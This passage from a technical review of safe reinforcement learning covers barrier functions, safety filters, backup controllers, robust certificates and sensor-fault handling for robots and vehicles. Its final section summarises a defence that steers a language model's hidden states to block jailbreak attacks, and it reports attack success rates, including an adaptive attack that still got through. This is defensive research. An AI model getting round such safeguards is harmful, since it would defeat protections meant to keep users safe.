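To ensure the filter always has a solution, He and colleagues build a reserve λ into the training target: at every certified state, some action must have an exact score of at least λ. Suppose the learned score is wrong by at most Δ, and the filter accepts actions with a learned score of at least λ − Δ. The action required by the training target then always passes, because its learned score is at least λ − Δ. Any action that passes has an exact score of at least λ − 2Δ, which is zero or more if Δ ≤ λ/2. The next state is then certified too, so the filter also has a solution there. In the pendulum test λ was 0.05,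 so the learned score had to be accurate to within 0.025 everywhere. Without the reserve, the theorem limits violations to Δ, and only while the filter keeps finding solutions.

He and colleagues tested the filters from 551 start states near the edge of the certified set, with three existing controllers, two of them neural networks. The filters made all three safer, and performance fell by at most about 34 per cent. With the reserve and an unrestricted network for q, almost all trajectories stayed in the certified set, but the quadratic form, a less flexible score, kept to the limits more reliably. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the solver, which returned poor solutions for the unrestricted network. They filtered only finished controllers, so the experiment doesn't show how such a score affects a policy that is still learning.

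### Training with the filter and then removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter during training and remove it afterwards. They argue that a humanoid robot has too little onboard computing power and too noisy an estimate of its own state for a filter to work well on it. Their method therefore trains a policy that should not need correcting.

They designed the barrier functions by hand. In a two-dimensional navigation task, h is the distance from the edge of the robot to the nearest obstacle or wall. This is a valid CBF because the simulated robot sets its velocity v directly and has no momentum. The condition is

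∇h·v ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. With one linear inequality, the filter needs no solver. If a proposed velocity falls short, a formula adds just enough velocity in the direction of ∇h.

The reward penalizes the proposal by the amount it breaks the inequality, and adds a second penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected velocities. The learner can therefore distinguish a blocked proposal from an acceptable one. Yang and colleagues trained policies with and without each component and ran them in 1,000 random environments. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

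| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9 |
| Neither | – | 51.4 |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse when run without it than the policy with no safety training. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to the policy and filter together.

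When the policy runs without a filter, most of its safety comes from the barrier reward. Adding the filter during training raised success from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, which is well within sampling error. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the velocity, the gap widened, with success at 91.7 per cent for the policy trained with the filter and 87.6 per cent for the one trained without it. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up convergence. Keeping it on after training cut the share of unsuccessful runs from 7.3 to 1.0 per cent.

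Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to control its 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. They defined barriers on simplified descriptions of the robot. For obstacles, h is the distance between two circles, and for stairs it is the distance from the moving foot to the next riser. The real robot ran the policy without a filter. It steered around obstacles when its velocity command pointed into them, and it climbed stairs indoors and outdoors. On steps 30 cm high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the barrier terms, but climbed up and down with the CBF-RL policy. These are demonstrations of individual runs and do not provide a failure rate.

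Without the filter, the policy has no formal guarantee. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers controllers that satisfy the barrier condition at every state. It shows that the condition, derived for continuous time, still works in a simulator with small time steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. Nothing guarantees that the trained network satisfies the condition, and the 7.3 per cent of unsuccessful runs suggest that it sometimes doesn't. A solver could check the network and h together as a barrier certificate for that one policy. This should be feasible for the navigation task, but the humanoid is a far larger system than solvers have handled.

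Missing information is a better reason to remove this filter than computing time, since the filter's formula takes only a few multiplications. On the stairs, the robot has no sensor that detects the next riser and relies on measurements of its own joints and motion. It therefore cannot compute h, which is available during training because the simulation includes the riser's position. The robot locates obstacles with a depth camera, so a filter for obstacles could run on the robot, subject to the camera's error.

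### Simulating a backup controller

The hand-designed scores of Ames and colleagues started from an evasive manoeuvre such as full braking. If a computer can simulate that manoeuvre at every decision, nobody needs to write or learn a formula for its result. A backup barrier function does this with a backup policy, a small base set that some controller can provably keep forward invariant, and a time horizon T. The score of a state is the lower of two numbers:

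- the smallest safety margin while the backup policy runs for T seconds;
- the margin by which the system is inside the base set at the end.

If the score is zero or more, the backup policy can bring the system safely to the base set, where the base controller can keep it forever. A backup barrier computes this minimum by simulation, whereas So and colleagues train a network to predict a similar one. The filter always has a solution at a certified state, because the backup policy's action satisfies the constraints.

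The backup policy determines how large the certified set is. Hand-written backup policies often recover the system from only a few states, so Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train one in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is βᴺ, with β below 1, for reaching the base set safely in N steps, and zero otherwise. Nobody has to verify the trained network, because the simulation shows whether it recovers the system from the current state. As in So and colleagues' method, a poor backup policy only shrinks the certified set.

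The task policy then trains with the filter as its last layer. Because the layer is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. With several controls, useful gradients remain in the directions the constraints leave free. The car has only one control, so its gradient would still be zero throughout the blocked range.

This method requires more prior knowledge than most learned scores do. The user must know the equations of motion, which must be deterministic, with the action entering linearly. Yun and colleagues expect a differentiable simulator to work too. The user must supply formulas for the safety limits and prove that the base set is invariant. Yun and colleagues obtain the base set from a linear controller near an equilibrium, which is much easier than certifying the whole region. The proof also assumes that every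 run starts in the certified set and that the controller updates fast enough.

The experiments used a three-variable vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a ten-variable drone flying a vertical loop beneath a ceiling. Both reference paths leave the safe region, so perfect tracking would be unsafe. Each method had ten trained policies, each tested in 1,000 episodes. The table gives the mean tracking error over the middle half of the results and the share of safe episodes.

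| Method | Vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 0.53 m / 100% | 0.59 m / 100% |
| Hand-written backup policy | 0.97 m / 100% | 1.34 m / 100% |
| CBF-RL, filter kept on | 1.75 m / 100% | 3.71 m / 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m / 97.8% | 1.99 m / 100% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m / 100% | 1.14 m / 99.9% |
| SAC, cost limit | 0.52 m / 30.0% | 1.94 m / 58.6% |

Model predictive shielding also simulates a backup policy, but it either accepts a proposed action or hands control to the backup, whereas a backup barrier can make smaller corrections. The learned backup policy helped most when the drone was close to the ceiling, where it could recover from 69.3 per cent of the tested states, up from 35.5 per cent. In a separate test of the vehicle with a longer horizon, the certified set covered 98 per cent of the largest possible set on the cross-section that Yun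 and colleagues examined.

In two further drone tests, Yun and colleagues found that safety depended on having the filter in place after training, and that training with it improved performance. When they removed the filter after training, no episodes were safe. The policy was rewarded for following a loop that goes through the ceiling, and it had learned to rely on the filter to hold it back. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking error was 41 to 45 per cent higher than with end-to-end training.

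The results are less informative about CBF-RL. Yun and colleagues kept CBF-RL's filter on, so they did not test whether its policies are safe without it. They also had to choose the barrier functions. The barrier function for the drone corrects only the thrust and does not use rotation, which probably explains much of the tracking error.

The experiment by Oh and colleagues is a cleaner comparison of a learned score and a simulation, because both filters used the same fallback policy. The filter that used the learned score allowed some violations, while the one that used the simulation allowed none. However, the simulation had an exact copy of the car's dynamics, which would not be available for a real car.

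### Choosing among certified controllers

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to choose from a table of feedback controllers, all designed to keep a drone inside the same safe set, rather than to choose thrust and torque directly. It uses neither a filter nor a learned score. If every controller keeps the drone in the set from every state in it, then every policy is safe, even one that picks controllers at random, so exploration needs no additional safeguard.

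The designer must know the drone's full equations of motion, including its mass and inertia, to cancel their nonlinear parts and certify each controller. In simulations with 14 state variables, Tsai and colleagues ran the trained policy, two noisier versions of it and a random policy 40 times each, and no run was unsafe. The trained policy earned an average reward of −1,873 and switched controllers 27 times per run, while the random policy earned −2,353 with 987 switches. For each policy, 40 safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

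The proof as written shows that each controller is safe when used alone, but it does not cover switching between them, because each controller has its own Lyapunov function and therefore its own invariant ellipse. Suppose one controller guarantees that x² + 4y² never increases, and another guarantees that 4x² + y² never increases. From the point x = 2, y = 0, the second controller may let y reach 4. If the policy then switches to the first controller, x may reach 8, and another switch could take the system even further.

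A single Lyapunov function that works for every controller in the table would close this gap, and a long enough minimum time between switches could too. Tsai and colleagues impose a holding time to limit switching, but they do not derive its length from the Lyapunov functions. The theorem also places no limits on thrust or torque. The clean runs suggest that neither problem mattered in this hovering task, but both could matter in an aggressive manoeuvre.

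### What would settle the choice

To test whether a filter can be removed after training, researchers would need to keep the robot, the barrier function and the training budget fixed. They would train policies with the filter, with the barrier reward and with both, then run each with and without the filter. The filter should use the robot's own sensor readings, because Yang and colleagues' best argument is that a filter may lack the information it needs. Researchers should report task reward, failures and the number of steps at which the filter found no solution. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy without a filter fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs would take 2,995 runs without a failure. In the navigation test, the best policy without a filter was unsuccessful in 7.3 per cent of runs.

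Choosing between a learned score and a simulated backup requires a different experiment. Both filters should use the same backup policy and run on the robot's own computer, one simulating the policy and the other using a network trained to predict the outcome. Yun and colleagues' drone controller takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a data-centre graphics card, and a small onboard computer may be much slower. If the simulation finishes in time and its model of the robot is accurate, the learned score has no advantage, because it only approximates the number the simulation calculates. The experiment should therefore also include a robot whose model is slightly wrong, and a score learned from that robot's own data.

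## Whether the certificate holds when dynamics, sensors or policy change

A solver proves a certificate correct for one set of equations, and test runs bound the failure rate only under the test conditions. The machine may later run with worn brakes, a dirty sensor or a retrained policy. Researchers disagree about how to keep a guarantee valid after such changes. Some build a tolerance for them into the certificate before deployment. Others doubt that anyone can know the right tolerance in advance, so they have the machine re-estimate its dynamics as it runs.

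### What a model error costs

Suppose a filter has checked that the predicted next state ŝ′ satisfies h(ŝ′) ≥ κ·h(s), and the true next state s′ is never further than e from the prediction. If h has Lipschitz constant L, the two scores differ by at most L·e, so

h(s′) ≥ h(ŝ′) − L·e ≥ κ·h(s) − L·e.

Each step can therefore cost up to L·e more than the invariance condition allows. Over t steps,

h(sₜ) ≥ κᵗ·h(s₀) − L·e·(1 + κ + … + κᵗ⁻¹).

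For κ below 1, the sum in brackets stays below 1/(1 − κ), so with κ = 0.95 the total loss is less than 20·L·e. With κ = 1, the losses can add up without limit. The machine may leave the certified set, so the bound also requires the filter to keep finding acceptable actions slightly outside that set. If the filter does this, and every unsafe state scores below −L·e/(1 − κ), the machine stays safe.

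In the car example, suppose the model assumes braking at 2 m/s² when the worn brakes deliver only 1.8. The car makes ten decisions a second, so under full braking from 6 m/s, the speed predicted for the next decision is 0.02 m/s too low. For speeds up to 6 m/s, the score d − v²/4 has a Lipschitz constant of about 3.16, so the formula bounds the loss of score in that step at 0.063. The actual loss is 0.059. Stopping takes about 33 steps, over which the formula bounds the total loss at 2.1. The actual total is only 1.0, because the same braking error lowers the score less at lower speeds. If the car starts 10 m from the wall at 6 m/s, its score is 1 and it stops just as it touches the wall.

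One repair is to require h(ŝ′) ≥ κ·h(s) + L·e. At the edge of the certified set, the action must then raise the predicted score, and full braking only keeps d − v²/4 constant. The designer therefore needs a more cautious score, such as d − v²/3, which assumes braking at 1.5 m/s². At 6 m/s, full braking should raise this score by about 0.2 per step, more than the 0.08 by which the error can lower it. But the certified set at that speed then starts 12 m from the wall instead of 9 m.

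Kaypak and colleagues prove a version of this result for PECTS, whose test, Γ ≥ 0, already includes a deduction for noise. Let ε_μ be a bound on the distance between the true average next state and the one predicted by the ensemble member in use. Let ε_q be a bound on how far the true spread exceeds the predicted spread. If an action passes the test with Γ = ν, then

E[h(s′)] ≥ κ·h(s) + ν − L·(ε_μ + ε_q).

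The invariance condition therefore holds on the real machine if ν is at least L·(ε_μ + ε_q). At top speed, the simulated unicycle moves 3 cm per step. If its wheels slipped by 10 per cent and the model had not learned this, ε_μ would be 0.003, more than twice the deduction for noise. If the planner had to allow for that error at every step, the robot could stand still only where its score was at least 0.086, compared with 0.026 for noise alone.

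These error bounds are hard to establish. They compare the model with the true average and spread at every state the robot reaches, but a log usually contains one noisy outcome for each state and action. Held-out data can show that errors are small on average, or at most states, but the proposition requires a bound at every step. The planner also searches for actions with high predicted reward, which can include actions whose outcomes the model gets wrong. Training rewards a small surplus in Γ, but only on recorded transitions. The result also assumes a fixed score and ensemble, but PECTS retrains both, so an engineer would have to establish new bounds after each update.

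### Building in a tolerance

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) sets the tolerance before deployment. It builds on the kind of certificate that Mandal and colleagues used for docking a spacecraft, in which a value V, high at unsafe states, must fall by at least ε at every step on the way to the goal. In the robust version, V must fall by at least ε for every next state within δ of the predicted one in each coordinate. The deviation can differ at each step and can be the worst possible within that bound. The certificate therefore covers wrong equations, wind and weak actuators, provided their combined effect on the next state stays within δ.

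By the same argument as before, a certificate V that falls by ε in the model falls by at least ε − L·δ on the machine, so it still falls for any δ below ε/L. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training for this. The first penalises the network if an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant exceeds a chosen limit. The second requires V to fall by ε + L·δ at each sample. The third uses gradient ascent to search near the predicted next state for the point where V is highest, and penalises V if it does not fall enough there.

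Each method ran in a counterexample loop with the Marabou verifier. A binary search then found the largest δ for which Marabou could prove the robust condition. The table gives the average over five runs.

| Training | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Docking, 4 state variables |
|---|---|---|
| No robustness term | 0.0042 | 0.0086 |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 0.0072 | 0.0163 |
| Larger required fall | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |
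| Adversarial search | 0.0081 | 0.0124 |

The paper's improvement of "up to 4.6 times" comes from comparing pendulum radii of 0.0015 and 0.0084. On average over five runs, the best method on each task roughly doubled the radius.

For the spacecraft, the radius allows an unexpected change of up to 1.6 cm in position and 1.6 cm/s in velocity along each axis during every one-second step. Full thrust changes the velocity by 8.3 cm/s in that time, so the certificate tolerates a push of about a fifth of full thrust. The pendulum's margin is smaller. At 0.3 radians, the edge of its starting region, gravity adds 0.22 rad/s per step, so a 4 per cent error in the gravity term would use up the tolerance.

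The formula ε/L would have given much smaller radii. For docking with the Lipschitz limit, it gives 0.005, less than a third of the radius proved with Marabou. The formula also doesn't cover the edges of the goal and unsafe regions. Wang and colleagues overwrite V with fixed values inside these regions, so V jumps at the edges and has no Lipschitz constant there. If the predicted next state is just outside the unsafe region, a tiny deviation can put the real one inside, however smooth the network is. The certified radii don't rely on the formula because the solver checks the perturbed states directly.

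In simulation, Wang and colleagues also applied deviations larger than the certified radius. When an adversary chose deviations of up to 0.01 to raise V, the standard pendulum controller succeeded from 39 per cent of start states, and the robust controllers from 69 to 89 per cent. Random deviations of up to 0.05 caused no failures, even with the standard controller. But a controller that withstands random noise may still fail when the machine wears out, because random noise tends to cancel out, while a worn part can push the system the same way at every step. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) reports that changing a pendulum's physical parameters destabilised it more than the adversarial perturbations used in training did.

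Adversarial training did not generalise well beyond the perturbations used in training. In the docking task with adversarial deviations of 0.05, adversarially trained controllers succeeded from 17 per cent of start states, compared with 34 per cent for standard controllers and 83 to 86 per cent for controllers trained with Lipschitz bounds.

Searching for a low Lipschitz limit requires repeated training, and each counterexample loop can take up to 12 hours. For docking, a limit of 1 worked, but training with a limit of 0.8 did not finish within 12 hours. Both test systems are also small.

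### Re-estimating the dynamics during operation

A tolerance of a few per cent is too small for a robot that may have to carry twice its usual load. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* that learning a valid barrier for varying dynamics typically requires an explicit model or known bounds on the parameters that vary. Their method estimates the current dynamics from recent transitions and uses the estimate to filter actions, without a learned barrier.

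The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum, b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a). The functions gᵢ are neural networks, trained beforehand on a million simulated steps and frozen. During operation, the method updates only the weights bᵢ by solving a small least-squares problem. The policy takes these weights as input, so it can also adapt without retraining.

The filter also measures the model's error, where the robust certificate assumed a bound. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which sets a threshold eₜ from recent prediction errors so that about 2 per cent of errors should exceed it. The filter samples several actions from the policy and accepts those for which

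predicted safety margin − 2·L·eₜ > 0.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin, which could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum distance. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacles. If no sampled action passes, the filter executes the one with the highest result.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + p·(1 − δ), where δ is the 2 per cent error rate and p is the share of steps at which no action passes. This limit is 2 per cent if an action passes at every step, and 11.8 per cent if none passes at a tenth of the steps. The proof does not guarantee that any particular run will be free of collisions, because it limits only the share of time spent in unsafe states. It assumes that the threshold stays calibrated when the dynamics shift.

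The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks each. Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping varied between episodes, with values from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. Under these training conditions, RCPO, the underlying reinforcement-learning method, was unsafe on its own in only 0.6 to 2.5 per cent of steps. Adding the filter and a training term that discourages risky actions had mixed results. On one robot's goal-reaching task, the unsafe share fell from 2.50 per cent to between 1.96 and 2.34 per cent, depending on how many actions the filter sampled. On the same robot's button-pressing task, the share rose from 1.69 per cent in three of the four settings. Kwon and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to large prediction errors, which often led the filter to choose the wrong action.

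They also tested parameters from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. With three trained policies per method, they report that the full method stayed close to the best trade-off between reward and violations on every task in these tests. Episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to run.

The method is weakest just after a change. It assumes that the parameters stay fixed within an episode, and it applies the error margin only after collecting prediction errors for the first 100 steps of each episode. It also checks only one or two steps ahead. For a machine with momentum, checking the distance to an obstacle over so short a horizon can give a warning too late to brake, as with the score h = d for the car.

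A barrier that accounts for braking could use the same measured error, but re-estimating the brakes would not always help. If the car detects its worn brakes only when it is 9 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, it can no longer stop in time. An adaptive method therefore still needs a tolerance fixed in advance, large enough that the robot can still avoid failure when the estimate catches up. That tolerance can be smaller than the one a fixed certificate would need to cover every load and surface the robot might meet.

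### False sensor readings

A filter that receives a false state certifies the wrong action. When the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, it has to brake at 1.67 m/s² or more. If the speedometer shows 5 m/s, the filter computes a score of 3.75 instead of 1 and accepts braking at 0.5 m/s². Half a second later, the car is 7.06 m from the wall, moving at 5.75 m/s, and needs 8.27 m to stop. A runtime monitor that uses the same speedometer would compute its score from the same wrong speed.

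If the state estimate is always within e of the truth, the true state is certified whenever the estimated score is at least L·e, where L is the score's Lipschitz constant. The output barrier functions of Lindemann and colleagues similarly rely on a bounded sensor error. But a broken or hacked sensor can be wrong by any amount, so protection has to come from the other sensors.

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) trains a neural barrier to handle sensor faults. The designer lists the fault patterns to guard against, each a set of sensors that could be corrupted together. For each pattern, an extended Kalman filter estimates the state from a dynamics model and the noisy measurements of the remaining sensors. If the actual fault is on the list, at least one estimate uses no corrupted data. An action that satisfies the barrier constraints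 for all the estimates is therefore safe under any listed pattern.

Such an action may not exist, because corrupted readings can bias the remaining estimates. For example, one estimate could put a robot next to the left wall of a corridor and another next to the right wall. The method therefore adds an estimator for each pair of patterns that leaves out the sensors in either pattern. Suppose sensors A, B and C all measure speed, A wrongly shows 5 m/s, and B and C show the correct 6 m/s. With simple averages, the estimate without A is 6 m/s and the estimate without B is 5.5 m/s. The estimate without A and B is 6 m/s, which matches the estimate without A and suggests that the estimate without B includes a false reading.

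The number of corrupted sensors this design can tolerate depends on redundancy. If the list contains every set of k sensors out of q, some pairs of sets have no sensors in common, so excluding both leaves only q − 2k sensors, which must be enough to estimate the state. If any single sensor is enough, the design can tolerate one corrupted sensor out of three, or two out of five. If an estimate needs two sensors, it can tolerate only one out of five. The number of estimators also grows quickly. Guarding against any three corrupted sensors out of ten requires 120 patterns and 7,140 pairs of patterns.

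The Kalman filters also need a dynamics model. When the brakes wear out, the predicted speed no longer matches the measured one, and the mismatch can look like a sensor fault. If the system instead adapts its model to every mismatch, an attacker could use false readings to corrupt the model.

### Updating the policy

A barrier certificate covers only the policy it was proved for, so a retrained policy generally needs a new proof. A robust certificate can still apply after a small update. Suppose the new action differs from the old one by at most ρ at every certified state, and changing the action by one unit moves the next state by at most M. The certificate still applies if M·ρ is no more than δ, the disturbance to the next state that it tolerates. For the docking spacecraft, the average certified radius covers changes in thrust of up to about 0.19 newtons per axis, when full thrust is 1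 newton. A change that large would leave no tolerance for wind-like disturbances or model error. Reinforcement-learning algorithms that limit the size of an update usually limit its average over visited states, so an engineer would have to check the largest change separately.

A valid CBF with a filter still works after any policy update if the dynamics and actuators stay the same, because its condition does not depend on the policy. A barrier certificate for the old policy can be used in the same way if the engineer keeps that policy on the machine as a fallback. The filter lets the new policy act whenever its action meets the certificate's condition. If no better action is available, the filter can use the old policy's action, which still meets the condition.

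An unverified learned score is less dependable after a policy update, even with a filter. The new policy may visit states that earlier policies avoided, where the score had little training data. If the score wrongly certifies an irrecoverable state on a shortcut to high reward, further training can draw the policy towards that state, and the filter would not block it.

### Barriers inside a language model

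*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to language models. Its method, BarrierSteer, uses the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for each piece of text, as the system's state. It trains barriers to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses. It treats the change from one hidden state to the next as the dynamics and assumes it can set this change freely. On the model Ministral-8B, BarrierSteer cut the average success rate of nine attack methods used in training from 51.2 to 0.8 per cent. An adaptive attack not used in training still succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent. The guarantee is local to each step and applies to hidden states, not to the text itself. It assumes the one-step approximation is accurate and the learned barriers capture what makes a response unsafe.
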